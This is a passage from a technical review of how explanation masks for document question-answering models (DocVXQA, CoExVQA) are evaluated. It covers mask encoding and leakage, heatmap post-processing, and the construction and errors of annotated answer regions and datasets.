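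The radiologists' rankings measure plausibility. They agree with the EVAL-X results on REAL-X but not on L2X. The radiologists ranked L2X last, although its accuracy under EVAL-X was slightly higher than that of BASE-X and INVASE. The test set had only 300 images, so those small differences in accuracy mean little.

### What later definitions change

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated encoding without giving a general definition of it. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supplied one. Suppose the selector keeps region v, whose contents are a. The explanation encodes if, for some masks that the selector actually produces,

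P(y | contents of v are a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | contents of v are a).

This covers both the single pixel and the missing header. A cell containing "$180,000" might be the net or the gross total. If a selector trained to find the gross total chose that cell, it is much more likely to be the gross total, but nothing in the cell shows this.

The definition also exposes a weakness in EVAL-X. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode, but when a size limit makes that score unattainable, an encoding explanation can score higher than one that does not. They tested this with images made of four patches, in which a colour on the left, the equivalent of the header, determined which of two animal pictures on the right set the label. REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, but when they limited it to one patch, so that it could not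 keep both the colour and the animal, it kept the relevant animal and left out the colour on every image.

Explanations of text classifiers can also encode the answer without EVAL-X detecting it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) presents two methods that deliberately encode a model's verdict on film reviews in the choice of words. One of them escaped detection at every length tested, from 10 to 100 tokens. Puli and colleagues illustrate how such a code can work with an explanation that marks the word "terrible" for a negative review, even though the word describes the reviewer's day. The evaluator doesn't flag the word because it usually goes with the label.

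Puli and colleagues' own evaluator, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score for any information carried by the selection itself. With a large enough penalty, it ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does, even when the one that encodes is more useful. In the animal experiment, where higher scores are better, STRIPE-X gave −0.61 to a mask that always showed the bottom right patch and −0.87 to one that showed the relevant animal without the colour. On an invoice, a mask that found the right cell but omitted its heading would encode, and a box that always covered the bottom right corner would not, but the mask would be more useful to the clerk.

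They also used STRIPE-X on explanations written by Llama 3, a language model. Each short review applied one adjective to the writer's day and another to a film, and a final sentence sometimes told the reader to swap them. The researchers asked the model to judge the film and list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied to the film.

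Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set a stricter standard. They prove that a selection leaks no information about the label or the hidden features only if its probability depends solely on the features it reveals. They then tested four methods (L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet) on a small problem for which they could calculate the best results possible without leakage. All four did better than that limit, so they must leak.

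Their alternative, SUWR, reveals features step by step and bases each choice only on what it has already revealed. It can't leak, but it has to make its first choice without seeing any of the input. To find the total on an invoice, it would have to start from the same place on every page and keep everything it revealed along the way. A mask head that scans the whole page and shows one row will almost inevitably leak by this standard, so for documents it is more useful to ask how much the hidden content matters to a reader.

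### What an answer box would catch

An annotated box doesn't depend on any evaluator's training, but it detects only some forms of encoding. The table compares a box around the gross total with a pair of boxes around the total and its heading.

| What the mask keeps | Box around the value | Boxes around the value and heading |
|---|---|---|
| A blank patch whose position stands for the answer | Exposes it | Exposes it |
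| The same figure on the credit-limit line | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| The right cell without its heading | Misses it | Exposes it |
| The right cell and heading, plus a coded blank patch | Misses it | Misses it |

The missing heading is the most awkward case, because a mask that covers exactly the value gets a perfect score against the value box. Even full evidence boxes can't rule out a code (last row), since one extra patch would hardly change the overlap.

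A low score doesn't prove encoding either. The selector may have missed the evidence, and a patch that looks meaningless can be informative. SUWR correctly classified an image of a bag from three patches on its edges and an empty one at the top. The method had no way to send a code, so although the empty patch looks like one, its emptiness must have been informative.

### How far this applies to DocVXQA

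For a mask to pass on the answer in code, one network must produce the code and another must have learned to interpret it. DocVXQA's mask head could produce one because it receives information from the whole page. Souibgui and colleagues froze the decoder, so it can't learn what a coded mask means, which makes such a code harder to learn but still possible. The encoder, which they did train, could learn to turn a visible patch in a certain position into numbers from which the unchanged decoder writes "$180,000".

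Other features of the system also make a code less likely. Answers can be almost any string, so positions learned for the training answers would help little with a new sum of money. The learning rate is only 0.0000001, so each training step moves the weights very little. ColPali's heatmap pulls the mask towards places that resemble the question, whatever the answer is.

The version trained without ColPali provides some evidence against a working code. It kept 2% of the page and answered 19% of the questions correctly, whereas a working code could have produced many more correct answers with far fewer patches. But Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leaky selectors overfit, so a code might have worked on the training pages and failed on new ones. Souibgui and colleagues also removed blank patches from the masks before scoring them, which would have destroyed any code that used those patches.

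The missing header is a more realistic concern. It can occur without the answering network learning anything, so freezing all of Pix2Struct would not prevent it. Without the prior, DocVXQA often produced masks that showed only the answer, as one would expect from the second lemma. Only the prior discourages such masks.

DocVXQA's comparison with other methods can't show how much encoding remains, because it scored all the masks with its own fine-tuned Pix2Struct. If this was the version trained alongside the mask head, it may have adapted to DocVXQA's masks and given them an advantage. If it was the earlier version, it had been trained only on full pages, so masked pages were unfamiliar to it.

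A check in the style of EVAL-X would train a separate Pix2Struct on pages with random regions hidden, then give it DocVXQA's masks. The hidden share would have to vary during training, because DocVXQA typically keeps about a quarter of the page, while hiding each region by coin flip would keep about half. This evaluator could expose a mask that encodes the answer in its pattern of blank patches. But it would still copy a lone number from the right cell, so the check would not reveal that the mask had left out the heading.

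## How post-processing turns a heatmap into a region

DocVXQA's mask head gives every patch of a page a score between 0 and 1, but a person using the system sees at most three boxes. Souibgui and colleagues get from the scores to the boxes with a few fixed rules:

1. Discard patches with a variance below 0.01, which count as background.
2. Hide the remaining patches that score below a threshold, such as 0.7.
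3. Join the patches that touch into connected regions.
4. Draw a box around each region.
5. Rank the boxes by score and keep the top k, normally three.

These rules are not used in training, where a patch that scores 0.6 stays partly visible. With a threshold of 0.7, the same patch disappears unless a box encloses it. The published accuracy figures are for answers the model read from the boxed pages, so they depend on the rules as well as the learned mask.

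### Removing blank paper

Variance measures how much the pixel values in a patch differ from their average, so a clean white patch has a variance of zero. The paper gives no scale for its cut-off of 0.01. If pixel values ran from 0 for black to 1 for white, a white patch with 1% black ink would have a variance of about 0.01, so patches with almost any ordinary print would survive. Pale print could fall below the cut-off. For example, light grey text with a fifth of the contrast of black, covering a fifth of the patch, would give a variance of 0.0064.

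The rule exists because heatmaps often mark blank parts of the page. Souibgui and colleagues show an extreme case in which much of the raw mask for a question about one item in a research budget lay on blank background.

One likely cause lies in vision transformers, the type of network that usually processes image patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that these networks produce unusually large internal values for some patches, mainly in uninformative background areas, and reuse those patches for internal computations. When the researchers added a few extra inputs called registers, the networks used those instead, and the maps became smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large values to particular neurons and edited their activations to imitate registers.

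The same effect may appear in ColPali-style maps. *NeoMME* (2026), a paper on another retrieval model, maps the word "hour" onto a chart of electricity generation. The strong responses fall sensibly on the title, the axis label and the numbered hours. But the paper warns that some responses on background patches may come from these large internal values rather than anything printed there, and it treats the map only as a qualitative diagnostic.

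If the network has stored information about the whole page in a blank patch, its answer may depend on that patch, so a high score there can be correct. Deleting the patch from the map makes the explanation more plausible but possibly less faithful. This matters less for DocVXQA's final answer, because the model produces that answer in a new pass over the masked page, and hiding a blank patch removes no text.

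Much of a typical page is blank. In *DocPrune*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided pages into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and counted a patch as background only if every pixel had the page's most common value. On average, 36% of patches qualified. Their full method removes background patches, then patches unrelated to the question, and then more patches inside the answering model. It dropped 47% of the patches before the vision encoder, yet when the model received one page, F1, a score for word overlap with the correct answer, rose from 30.8 to 32.0.

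Filters of this kind sometimes remove text as well. *Index-Preserving Lightweight Token Pruning for Efficient Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a classifier to separate text patches from background, but its masks were often fragmented and missed parts of the text. Extending the mask to neighbouring patches recovered much of the missing text. Even so, the classifier removed every patch from two images in a set of receipts, and an explanation filtered in this way would be blank.

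### Thresholds and boxes

On the invented invoice, the label "Total amount" and the value "$180,000" share a row, with blank paper between them. Suppose the learned mask covers the whole row. Background removal deletes the gap and leaves two separate regions, even though the continuity penalty discourages such breaks during training. With k = 1, the reader would see only the label or the value, whichever scored higher, but with k = 3 the reader could see both.

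Drawing a box around the mask can also restore patches that the mask excluded. Suppose the mask forms an L, following a column of amounts down 20 patches and the total row across 20 patches. It contains 39 of the page's 1,024 patches, or 4%. The box around it contains 400 patches, or 39% of the page, including all the patches between the arms of the L, which had scored too low. The box may also include some of the blank patches that the first rule removed.

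Smoothing has a similar effect. In *DocPrune*, Choi and colleagues blur ColPali's similarity map to widen the marked area, because the question's keywords are often near the answer. On the invoice, blurring might spread the score from "Total amount" to whatever is printed beside it. If that included the value, the map would mark the answer because it is next to the label, even though the retrieval model hadn't matched it to the question.

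Souibgui and colleagues measured how the number of boxes affects DocVXQA:

| Boxes kept (k) | Accuracy | ANLS | Share of page visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 40% |

The top box covers 21% of the page on average, about a hundred times the area of the value on the invoice. The second and third boxes together add only 3 percentage points of area and 2 of accuracy. Going from three boxes to 100 adds another 16 points of area and 7 of accuracy. Fifty boxes would be better if accuracy were the only aim, but the researchers chose k = 3 as the best balance between conciseness and completeness, which is a judgement about what people want to look at.

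The threshold matters more than k in this range. In the earlier comparison on DocVQA, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 cut the visible area from 23% to 11% and accuracy from 0.38 to 0.30. That increase of 0.1 removes more than half of the displayed region, and the training loss gives no reason to prefer either value.

Souibgui and colleagues also compared results with and without post-processing. At thresholds of 0.7 and above, post-processing improved accuracy and ANLS while reducing the visible area. Lower thresholds gave higher accuracy, but only by showing much more of the page. Boxing may explain the gain at high thresholds because it fills holes in words that the threshold had broken up, while background removal and the limit on boxes may explain the smaller area. The comparison can't confirm this because it switches all the rules on or off together. If boxing is responsible, some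 of the improvement comes from patches that the learned mask had scored too low to keep.

For fairness, the researchers applied the same steps to every method in their comparison, but these steps can affect methods very differently. The continuity penalty encourages DocVXQA to produce a few solid regions, and three boxes can hold most of them. A raw attention map isn't trained this way and may break into dozens of specks, most of which a three-box limit would discard. The thresholds also differ between methods, from 0.00001 for attention rollout to 0.8 for DocVXQA. This is reasonable because the scores are on different scales, but it means the methods show different amounts of the page. It would be fairer to tune the threshold and k for each method on separate validation pages, then compare the methods at equal visible area.

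### Cleaning a heatmap before training on it

Indrehus and colleagues argue that DocVXQA needs extensive post-processing because the role of its mask is ambiguous. Their own system, CoExVQA, also depends on cleaning, but they clean the relevance priors before training, so the network learns to imitate a map that already excludes most of the blank paper.

They tested three priors. Two come from the retrieval models ColSmol-500M and ColQwen2.5. The third is Pix2Struct's cross-attention, which records how strongly the decoder draws on each patch as it writes the answer. After computing each map, the researchers cleaned it in three steps:

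1. They measured the variance in windows of 15 by 15 pixels and lowered the scores where it was small.
2. They normalised the scores across the page to suppress more of the noise.
3. They set the outer 7% of the page to zero, because the edges of scanned pages often produced high scores.

They chose 7% by trial and report that it removed most of the edge artefacts while preserving the content. If the 7% border applies to each side, it blanks 26% of the page's area, including about 2 centimetres at the top and bottom of an A4 sheet. Letterheads and page numbers are often there, and in one of DocVXQA's published examples the answer is the page number. A heatmap trained on these priors would learn to exclude those areas, whatever the question.

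The table shows how well the highest-scoring 30% of each map matched the answer boxes on the training pages. Recall is the share of the answer region that falls inside this selection. The validation results, some of which appeared earlier, are almost the same.

| Prior | Recall, before → after | Precision, before → after | "Sparsity", before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColQwen2.5 | 0.2969 → 0.7442 | 0.0062 → 0.0119 | 0.0013 → 0.5729 |
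| ColSmol-500M | 0.4159 → 0.7843 | 0.0089 → 0.0128 | 0.0016 → 0.5851 |
| Pix2Struct attention | 0.4466 → 0.9989 | 0.0104 → 0.0065 | 0.2580 → 0.9366 |

The paper's definition of sparsity doesn't match the last column of its table. The text defines sparsity as the fraction of activation above a small threshold. By that definition, the raw ColQwen2.5 map would be active on 0.13% of the page, less than one of its 512 patches, and cleaning would have raised that to 57%. Cleaning is supposed to switch patches off, so the numbers only make sense as the share of patches with scores near zero. This second reading also fits the paper's statement that cleaning at least halves the number of active patches for ColSmol-500M.

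The measures also give mixed results on whether cleaning helped. Recall rose for all three priors, but precision fell for Pix2Struct. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, got slightly worse (higher) for all three. Indrehus and colleagues present the overlap scores as a minimum check, because evidence relevant to a question can extend well beyond the answer. They chose ColSmol-500M for training because they judged it the best trade-off between covering the answer and staying concentrated.

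### How much of the gain is blank paper

The published averages also allow a comparison of recall with chance, which the paper does not make. Before cleaning, the ColQwen2.5 prior had no higher recall than a random 30% of the page would.

After cleaning, 57.3% of that prior's patches are near zero and 42.7% are active. If every answer lay on active patches, a random selection of those patches covering 30% of the page would contain about 70% of the answer region (0.30 / 0.427), compared with the measured 74%. The same calculation for ColSmol-500M gives 72%, compared with a measured 78%.

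Avoiding blank paper and page borders, which doesn't depend on the question, could therefore account for about nine-tenths of ColQwen2.5's gain. This estimate is probably slightly too high, because some answers lie in the border or in faint print, which cleaning would remove.

Even the raw scores of the other two priors, 0.42 and 0.45, don't show that those priors respond to the question. If 36% of a DocVQA page were blank, as in the documents that *DocPrune* examined, a map that avoided blank paper but was otherwise random would have a recall of 0.30 / 0.64, or 0.47.

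### When the top 30% is the whole page

The second check works out how much of the page the selection really covered. Precision multiplied by the selected area gives the amount of answer inside the selection. Recall multiplied by the answer's area gives the same amount, so

selected area = recall × answer area / precision.

For the raw maps, the selected area should be 30% of the page, and the equation then gives an average answer area of between 0.6% and 0.7% for all three priors. Using each prior's own estimate for its cleaned map gives the following:

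| Prior | Estimated answer area | Estimated selection after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| ColQwen2.5 | 0.63% of the page | 39% of the page |
| ColSmol-500M | 0.64% of the page | 39% of the page |
| Pix2Struct attention | 0.70% of the page | 107% of the page |

A selection can't be larger than the page. The excess arises because the inputs are averages over pages whose answers differ in size, so all these estimates are approximate. But they strongly suggest that the cleaned Pix2Struct prior's "top 30%" covered nearly the whole page. A selection that covers the whole page has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the answer's share of the page. The published values, 0.9989 and 0.0065, fit this almost exactly.

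Ties at zero would explain the high recall. After cleaning, about 94% of the Pix2Struct patches are near zero, so only 6% have a meaningful score. A program that selects the top 30% may therefore set its cut-off at zero and keep every patch that scores zero or more, which is the whole page. Indrehus and colleagues instead describe the high recall as expected, because cross-attention highlights what the decoder needs. But the same attention had a recall of only 0.4466 before cleaning, when far fewer of its scores were near zero.

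Ties may have affected the other two priors on pages with little text. If the selection covered about 13% of the pages completely and 30% of each remaining page, the average coverage would be the estimated 39%.

This makes the first check less certain. If the cleaned ColQwen2.5 map selected 39% of every page, a random choice of the same size among its active patches would contain about 92% of the answer region, well above the map's own recall. If the extra area came from a few fully selected pages, a random choice would benefit from the same ties, and the two recalls would probably be much closer. The averages are consistent with both cases. Breaking ties at random would remove the problem, because the selection would then always cover exactly 30% of the page.

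### Reading a score for a cleaned map

The cleaned Pix2Struct prior's recall is misleading on its own because it suggests that the prior found the answer on almost every page. The score before cleaning and the area selected are enough to correct that impression, and Indrehus and colleagues deserve credit for publishing enough figures to reconstruct both. Competing methods need the same treatment, including settings tuned for each. Otherwise, a comparison may measure how well the clean-up suits each map.

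The area and the score must be measured on the same selection. Georgiou's 59.7% hit rate describes the top-ranked text region on each page, but the filter used to produce it let through about 71% of the text the recognition software found. In a separate test on 80 questions, a looser filter that admitted nearly every region had a hit rate of 68.8%, and so did most versions of a stricter one. The hit rate is therefore a poor measure of how much text the filter let through.

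The heatmap's score also needs a suitable chance baseline. Georgiou's figure of 6.7% for random selection is one divided by 15, the average number of regions per page. That baseline at least chooses only among regions of text, whereas a random 30% of a page includes blank paper. For a patch heatmap, the equivalent is a text-only control, which selects patches at random from those that contain text, covers the same area on each page and goes through the same post-processing. Any advantage over this control must come from more than finding print. To test whether it comes from the question, an experimenter could also score the same model's map for a different question about the same page.

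A rough estimate of the text-only control favours DocVXQA. DocVXQA's boxes show 23% of the page. If 36% of the page is blank and the boxes contain only text, they show about 36% of the printed area (23/64). Boxes placed at random over the text would then contain the answer about 36% of the time. At the model's full-page accuracy of 0.51, this would give an accuracy of about 0.18, less than half of DocVXQA's 0.38. The figure for blank paper comes from other documents, and the estimate assumes that the model reads a boxed answer as well as it reads a full page, so only an experiment could give the true margin.

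## How annotated answer regions are made, and where they are wrong

A mask's overlap score depends on the annotated region as much as on the mask. An answer annotation marks only the answer. In the invented invoice, it would be a box around "$180,000" in the total row. An evidence annotation marks everything a reader needs in order to see why the answer is right, so it would also include the label "Total amount".

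An answer annotation can test whether a mask shows where the answer is, and an evidence annotation can test whether it shows what is relevant to the question, although what counts as relevant depends on the annotator's instructions. Neither can test whether the mask shows what the model used, because a box drawn on a page records only what makes the answer correct. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) make this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separating the features that determine the correct label from those that influence a model's prediction.

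### Matching the answer to the printed text

DocVQA supplies pages, questions and written answers, but no boxes around the answers. Indrehus and colleagues needed boxes to train CoExVQA to locate answers, so they searched for each written answer in the output of Amazon Textract, a commercial optical character recognition (OCR) service. Textract reads the text in a page image and returns each line with a box around it.

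OCR output often differs from the written answer in punctuation, spacing or a misread character. The program therefore makes two simplified versions of each string. The text version is in lower case, with spaces in place of punctuation, and the digit version keeps only the digits. It then looks for a matching line, trying six rules in this order:

1. The text versions are identical.
2. The digit versions are identical.
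3. The line's text version contains the answer's.
4. The line's digit version contains the answer's.
5. The text versions have a similarity of at least 0.82.
6. The digit versions have a similarity of at least 0.95.

Similarity is 1 − d / n, where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other and n is the length of the longer string. If no line passes, the program tries again with a second OCR engine, PaddleOCR, added to handle handwriting. If that fails too, the example gets no box. Otherwise the program enlarges the chosen box by 10% horizontally and 15% vertically.

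Indrehus and colleagues set the stricter threshold for digits because a single wrong digit makes a different number. This threshold allows almost no errors, since one wrong digit in an n-digit number gives a similarity of 1 − 1/n, which reaches 0.95 only when the number has at least 20 digits. The published counts of successful rules include no match from rule 6. Rule 5 is much looser. The text version of "$180,000" is "180 000", which has seven characters, so a line reading "$130,000" has a similarity of 0.86. That line would pass if the program applies rule 5 to numbers, as the listed order suggests. This could happen only when the earlier rules had found no match, for example because Textract had misread the correct figure.

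Most boxes come from simpler matches. In the training set, 79% of the Textract matches were identical in text or digits, 19% came from the two "contains" rules and 2% from rule 5. The "contains" rules affect the size of the box because the procedure as described keeps the box of the whole line. If Textract read the invoice's total row as one line, the "answer" box would cover the whole row, which is 12 times as large as the value, and would unintentionally become an evidence annotation.

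The enlargement also lowers the IoU of a prediction that fits the printed answer exactly. If 10% and 15% are the total increases in width and height, the labelled box has 1.265 times the area of the original, so the IoU would be only 0.79.

### The audit and the hand-made labels

Indrehus and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen validation examples by eye.

| Source of the box | Correct | Partial | Incorrect |
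|---|---|---|---|
| Textract | 168 | 0 | 9 |
| PaddleOCR | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| No box found | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 170 | 2 | 28 |

The paper's figure of 86% correct includes the two partial boxes. Half of the 28 failures had no box, and the researchers removed such examples from training. The error rate among the labels they used is therefore lower, since 14 of the 186 boxes in the sample were wrong, or 7.5%. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 12%. PaddleOCR did badly, but it supplied boxes for only about 2% of the examples.

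Removing the examples without boxes probably makes the remaining set easier than DocVQA as a whole. The removed examples make up 5.8% of the training set and 7.4% of the validation set, and their boxes were often missing because of poor scans and unreadable text. In one example, the answer was on a stamp and most of the text was upside down.

The researchers also annotated 300 examples by hand, 200 for training and 100 for validation. Retraining with these labels raised accuracy from 0.34 to 0.38 and ANLS from 0.43 to 0.48. They call the gain marginal and conclude that label quality is not the main bottleneck.

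It is hard to draw that conclusion from this experiment. The paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers mixed the 200 hand-made labels with the 37,182 automatic ones or trained on them alone. If they mixed them, the hand-made labels were only about 0.5% of the total, so a gain of four points is surprisingly large and may be mostly chance, since the paper reports one random seed. If they trained on the hand-made labels alone, 200 careful labels did better than 37,000 automatic ones, which would suggest that label quality matters a great deal. Accuracy and ANLS also score only the text of the answer, so the experiment can't show how much wrong boxes distort a localisation score.

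### When the same string appears twice

The matching procedure never uses the question. The invoice shows "$180,000" both as the total and as the customer's credit limit, so a question about either would get the same box.

The choice of box depends on how Textract divides the page into lines. If it reads each figure as a separate line and lists them from top to bottom, the first match is the credit limit. If it joins the credit limit to its label but reads the total on its own, the total is chosen, because a line identical to the answer takes priority over one that only contains it.

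If the annotated box is around the credit limit, a mask over the correct total scores zero, while the crude model that copied the credit limit appears to have located the answer exactly. The audit may have missed such cases. It counted a box as correct if the answer was fully inside it, so a checker who looked only for the string would have accepted a box around the wrong copy.

In *BoundingDocs*, Giovannini, Coppini and colleagues (2025) kept every occurrence of the answer. Their dataset combines existing collections of business documents into 249,016 questions about 48,151 documents. They ran Textract on the pages and compared each line with the answer by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the two share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In each line that was similar enough, they boxed only the words of the answer.

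The three ways of labelling the invoice treat the same masks differently:

| Labelling | Mask over the total | Mask over the credit limit |
|---|---|---|
| First match, if the credit limit comes first | Wrong | Right |
| Every occurrence | Right | Right |
| A person who reads the question | Right | Wrong |

Keeping every occurrence of the answer avoids penalising a mask that marks the right one, but it also accepts a mask that marks an unrelated one. Giovannini and colleagues found that the answer appeared more than once on the page in about 20% of cases. They examined 172 of these and found that 38% had at least one box around an unrelated occurrence. They therefore estimate that about 7% of all annotations are affected, although 38% of 20% is closer to 8%.

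The problem is worst for plain numbers, which also appear as page numbers and reference codes. All the boxes were valid for only 15 of 32 plain numbers, compared with 14 of 20 sums of money and all 8 acronyms.

The share also varies widely between sources. About 41% of the questions come from FATURA, a set of computer-generated invoices in which the researchers found no page with a repeated answer. If the 20% refers to all questions, roughly a third of the questions from the other sources have a repeated answer.

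Even a person may find it hard to decide which occurrences of an answer count. On one form for buying television advertising, the gross amount, $119,000.00, appears four times, twice as a total, once as the only entry in a column, and once as the sum of that column. Giovannini and colleagues accept all four because they refer to the same purchase. That seems reasonable, but a mask over the single entry would get full credit for a question about the gross amount, even though the two match only because the column has no other entries.

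*Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs* (2025) describes a later release that corrected a mismatch between page images and OCR text in some of the DocVQA material. The listed changes don't include a fix for repeated strings.

### Regions that people draw or check

A person who reads the question can choose the right copy, but the result depends on the instructions. In *Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People*, Chen, Anjum and Gurari (2022) built VizWiz-VQA-Grounding from photographs taken by people with visual impairments and the questions they asked about them. They kept 9,998 of the 32,842 pairs. They removed questions that had no answer, contained several questions in one, could refer to more than one region, or did not get the same answer from most respondents.

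Crowdworkers then outlined the region for the most popular answer. For a question about the colour of some clothes, the instructions asked for every area that would lead to the answer, not just the smallest area that would be enough. The researchers collected two outlines for each question and kept the larger, because the smaller usually lay inside it. These choices tend to make the annotated regions large. A patch of sleeve is enough to show that a shirt is blue, but would cover very little of the annotated region.

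The regions also tend to lie near the middle of the photograph. On a scale from 0 to 1, their centres average 0.48 across and 0.51 down, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A fixed mask over the middle would overlap many of them without using the question, so it is a useful baseline.

*VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that the VizWiz regions show where an answer object is, not why the answer is correct. However, the instruction to mark everything that leads to the answer sounds closer to a request for evidence. When the question is about the colour of a shirt, the answer object and the evidence are the same region.

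Their own benchmark has 1,157 samples with pixel masks marking the evidence. They took about 300 images for each domain from four existing datasets and generated another 200 for mathematics. For everyday scenes, the masks came with the images. For mathematics, the script that drew each diagram also produced its mask. For driving, robotics and science, a segmentation model, SAM3, made the masks, and human annotators redrew them when it failed to isolate the right object or part.

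Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each proposed five questions with answers per image, and three more about things that weren't in the image. Annotators chose the most precise candidate or wrote their own, which they did most often for counting questions. Other annotators then checked each question, answer and mask together. People made the final decisions, but the models' proposals influenced which questions are in the benchmark.

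*M3Grounder* (Venna, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger dataset, GroundingDocQA, with 200,000 documents and 2 million question-answer pairs. Its pixel masks can follow curved text. An automatic pipeline with a human checking stage produced the dataset, and a separate benchmark contains 5,000 human-verified pairs. The paper describes the dataset as released, but its project page still listed it as "coming soon" in June 2026.

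The masks come at three levels: the phrase, the line and the block of text. On the invoice, these might be the value, the total row and the whole table of charges. A learned mask can be compared with all three to see which it fits best. But the levels follow the page layout rather than the reasoning behind the answer. If a column heading is needed to show that a figure is the gross total, the line mask leaves the heading out, and the block mask includes it along with everything else in the table.

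### Labels chosen by a model

De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, replaced the annotator with a masking test. Layout software divides the page into elements such as paragraphs and tables. The researchers hide each element in turn and measure how much the perplexity of the known answer rises, where high perplexity means that the model finds the answer unlikely. The score of element Q is

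Δ(Q) = log(perplexity with Q hidden) − log(perplexity with the full page).

The element with the highest score becomes the label. The researchers discard examples whose top score is below 0.1 or exceeds the second by less than 0.1, which leaves 295,554. Three people marked the evidence for 100 sampled examples from each source. On the DocVQA examples that survived the filter, the chosen element matched their annotation 98.9% of the time.

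This label records what was necessary for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that did the labelling. A check with InternVL2.5, a model from a different family, suggests that the label is not peculiar to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Hiding the labelled element made the answer less likely for InternVL2.5 in 89% of the tested examples, and the average effect was about four times that of hiding a random element.

Repeated strings remain a problem because necessity tests miss redundant evidence. If the total and the credit limit are in different elements, both may score 0.1 or less, and the filter would drop the question. This keeps wrong labels out, but it also removes the cases where a model is most likely to read the right string from the wrong place.

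### Whether answer regions already existed

De Grandis and colleagues describe two datasets with human-annotated answer regions. VisualMRC has 30,000 question-answer pairs about web pages with marked regions, and DUDE has boxes for answers that appear word for word in its documents. Taken literally, Indrehus and colleagues' statement that "no existing dataset provides native answer-region annotations or question-relevancy heatmaps" is therefore wrong about answer regions.

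Other document datasets also appeared before the claim. *MMDocBench* (2024) requires models to give regions, *DRISHTIKON* (2025) has 509 pairs with regions for blocks, lines and words, and *BBox-DocVQA* (2025) supplies boxes from an automated pipeline. BoundingDocs includes boxes for 32,016 questions from the DocVQA family. These boxes come from OCR matching, so they aren't "native", but they could have been used to check the new ones.

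The narrower claim that DocVQA itself has no answer boxes would be correct. The part about heatmaps is also easier to defend, because these datasets mark regions only as relevant or not, with no degrees in between.

Existing datasets have errors too. De Grandis and colleagues found incorrect boxes and wrong page references in DUDE, and misaligned boxes in LongDocURL. In Paper-VISA, a model wrote the questions from pages with a box already drawn on them, and some of the questions mention the box.

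### Images in which the relevant region is known

Computer-generated images avoid matching errors because the program that draws an object also sets its position. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses 10,000 generated scenes, each with 3 to 10 solid shapes on a plain grey surface. For 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the mask marks only the object that the question is about.

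The other 100,000 questions involve counts, comparisons or spatial relations. The researchers found no unique way to define the relevant objects for these questions, so they made several masks for each one, based on the steps of the program that computes the answer. For "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", the narrowest mask contains only the cube. The next one adds the objects to its left, which a person would count. The broadest mask that still depends on the question contains every object selected at any step. Because the researchers control the image completely, they know where each object is, but they still have to decide which objects count as evidence.

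*AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a network may not rely on the features a synthetic dataset was built around. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by placing six kinds of geometric shape on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same range of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help a model predict the shape. The models reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have used the shapes, and a heatmap that marks the background is wrong. But a model might distinguish a square from a circle by one corner, and a mask of the whole square would then include more than the model used.

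FunnyBirds is a set of artificial bird images that takes its ground truth from the model. Researchers remove a part, such as a wing, from an image and measure the part's importance by how much the model's output changes. Because the images are artificial, removing a part leaves no hole or blur. The result describes the model's behaviour, but the test checks whether a part is necessary, so it can miss redundant parts. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend FunnyBirds to other kinds of data.

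### Where people look

Eye-tracking records which parts of a page people consult, without asking them to decide what counts as evidence. For the bachelor's thesis *Human Eye-Tracking for Driving Explainability in DocVQA*, Llopart Enajas (2025) recorded the eye movements of 30 people as they answered questions about pages from a set of 40 DocVQA documents. The analysis separated what they looked at before typing, while typing and just before the first keystroke. A consensus map kept the words that a large enough share of participants had looked at.

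These maps only weakly matched the attention of VT5, a document model. When both the model and the participants were right, the five words with the most attention from each overlapped by 19% on average.

Llopart Enajas then hid parts of the pages. VT5's accuracy stayed at 70.7% when only the consensus words and the answer were visible, but fell to 46.3% when the consensus words were hidden and the answer was still visible. The thesis concludes that what people look at is sufficient and necessary for the model.

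Both tests left the answer visible, so they measure only the effect of the surrounding context, not whether people's gaze would have led the model to the answer. The sufficiency result is also weak because hiding the rest of the page removes competing answers. The drop in the necessity test is more interesting because it suggests that VT5 needs context even when the answer is visible. But the drop amounts to only about ten questions, and the test had no control that hid the same amount of other text.

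The thesis recommends human gaze as ground truth for explanations. Gaze is good evidence of what people consult, but that includes places they checked and rejected. Someone looking for the total on the invoice might read the credit limit first and move on. A map of everything they looked at before typing would mark both figures, while their last fixation would probably mark only the total.

### Questions with no single region

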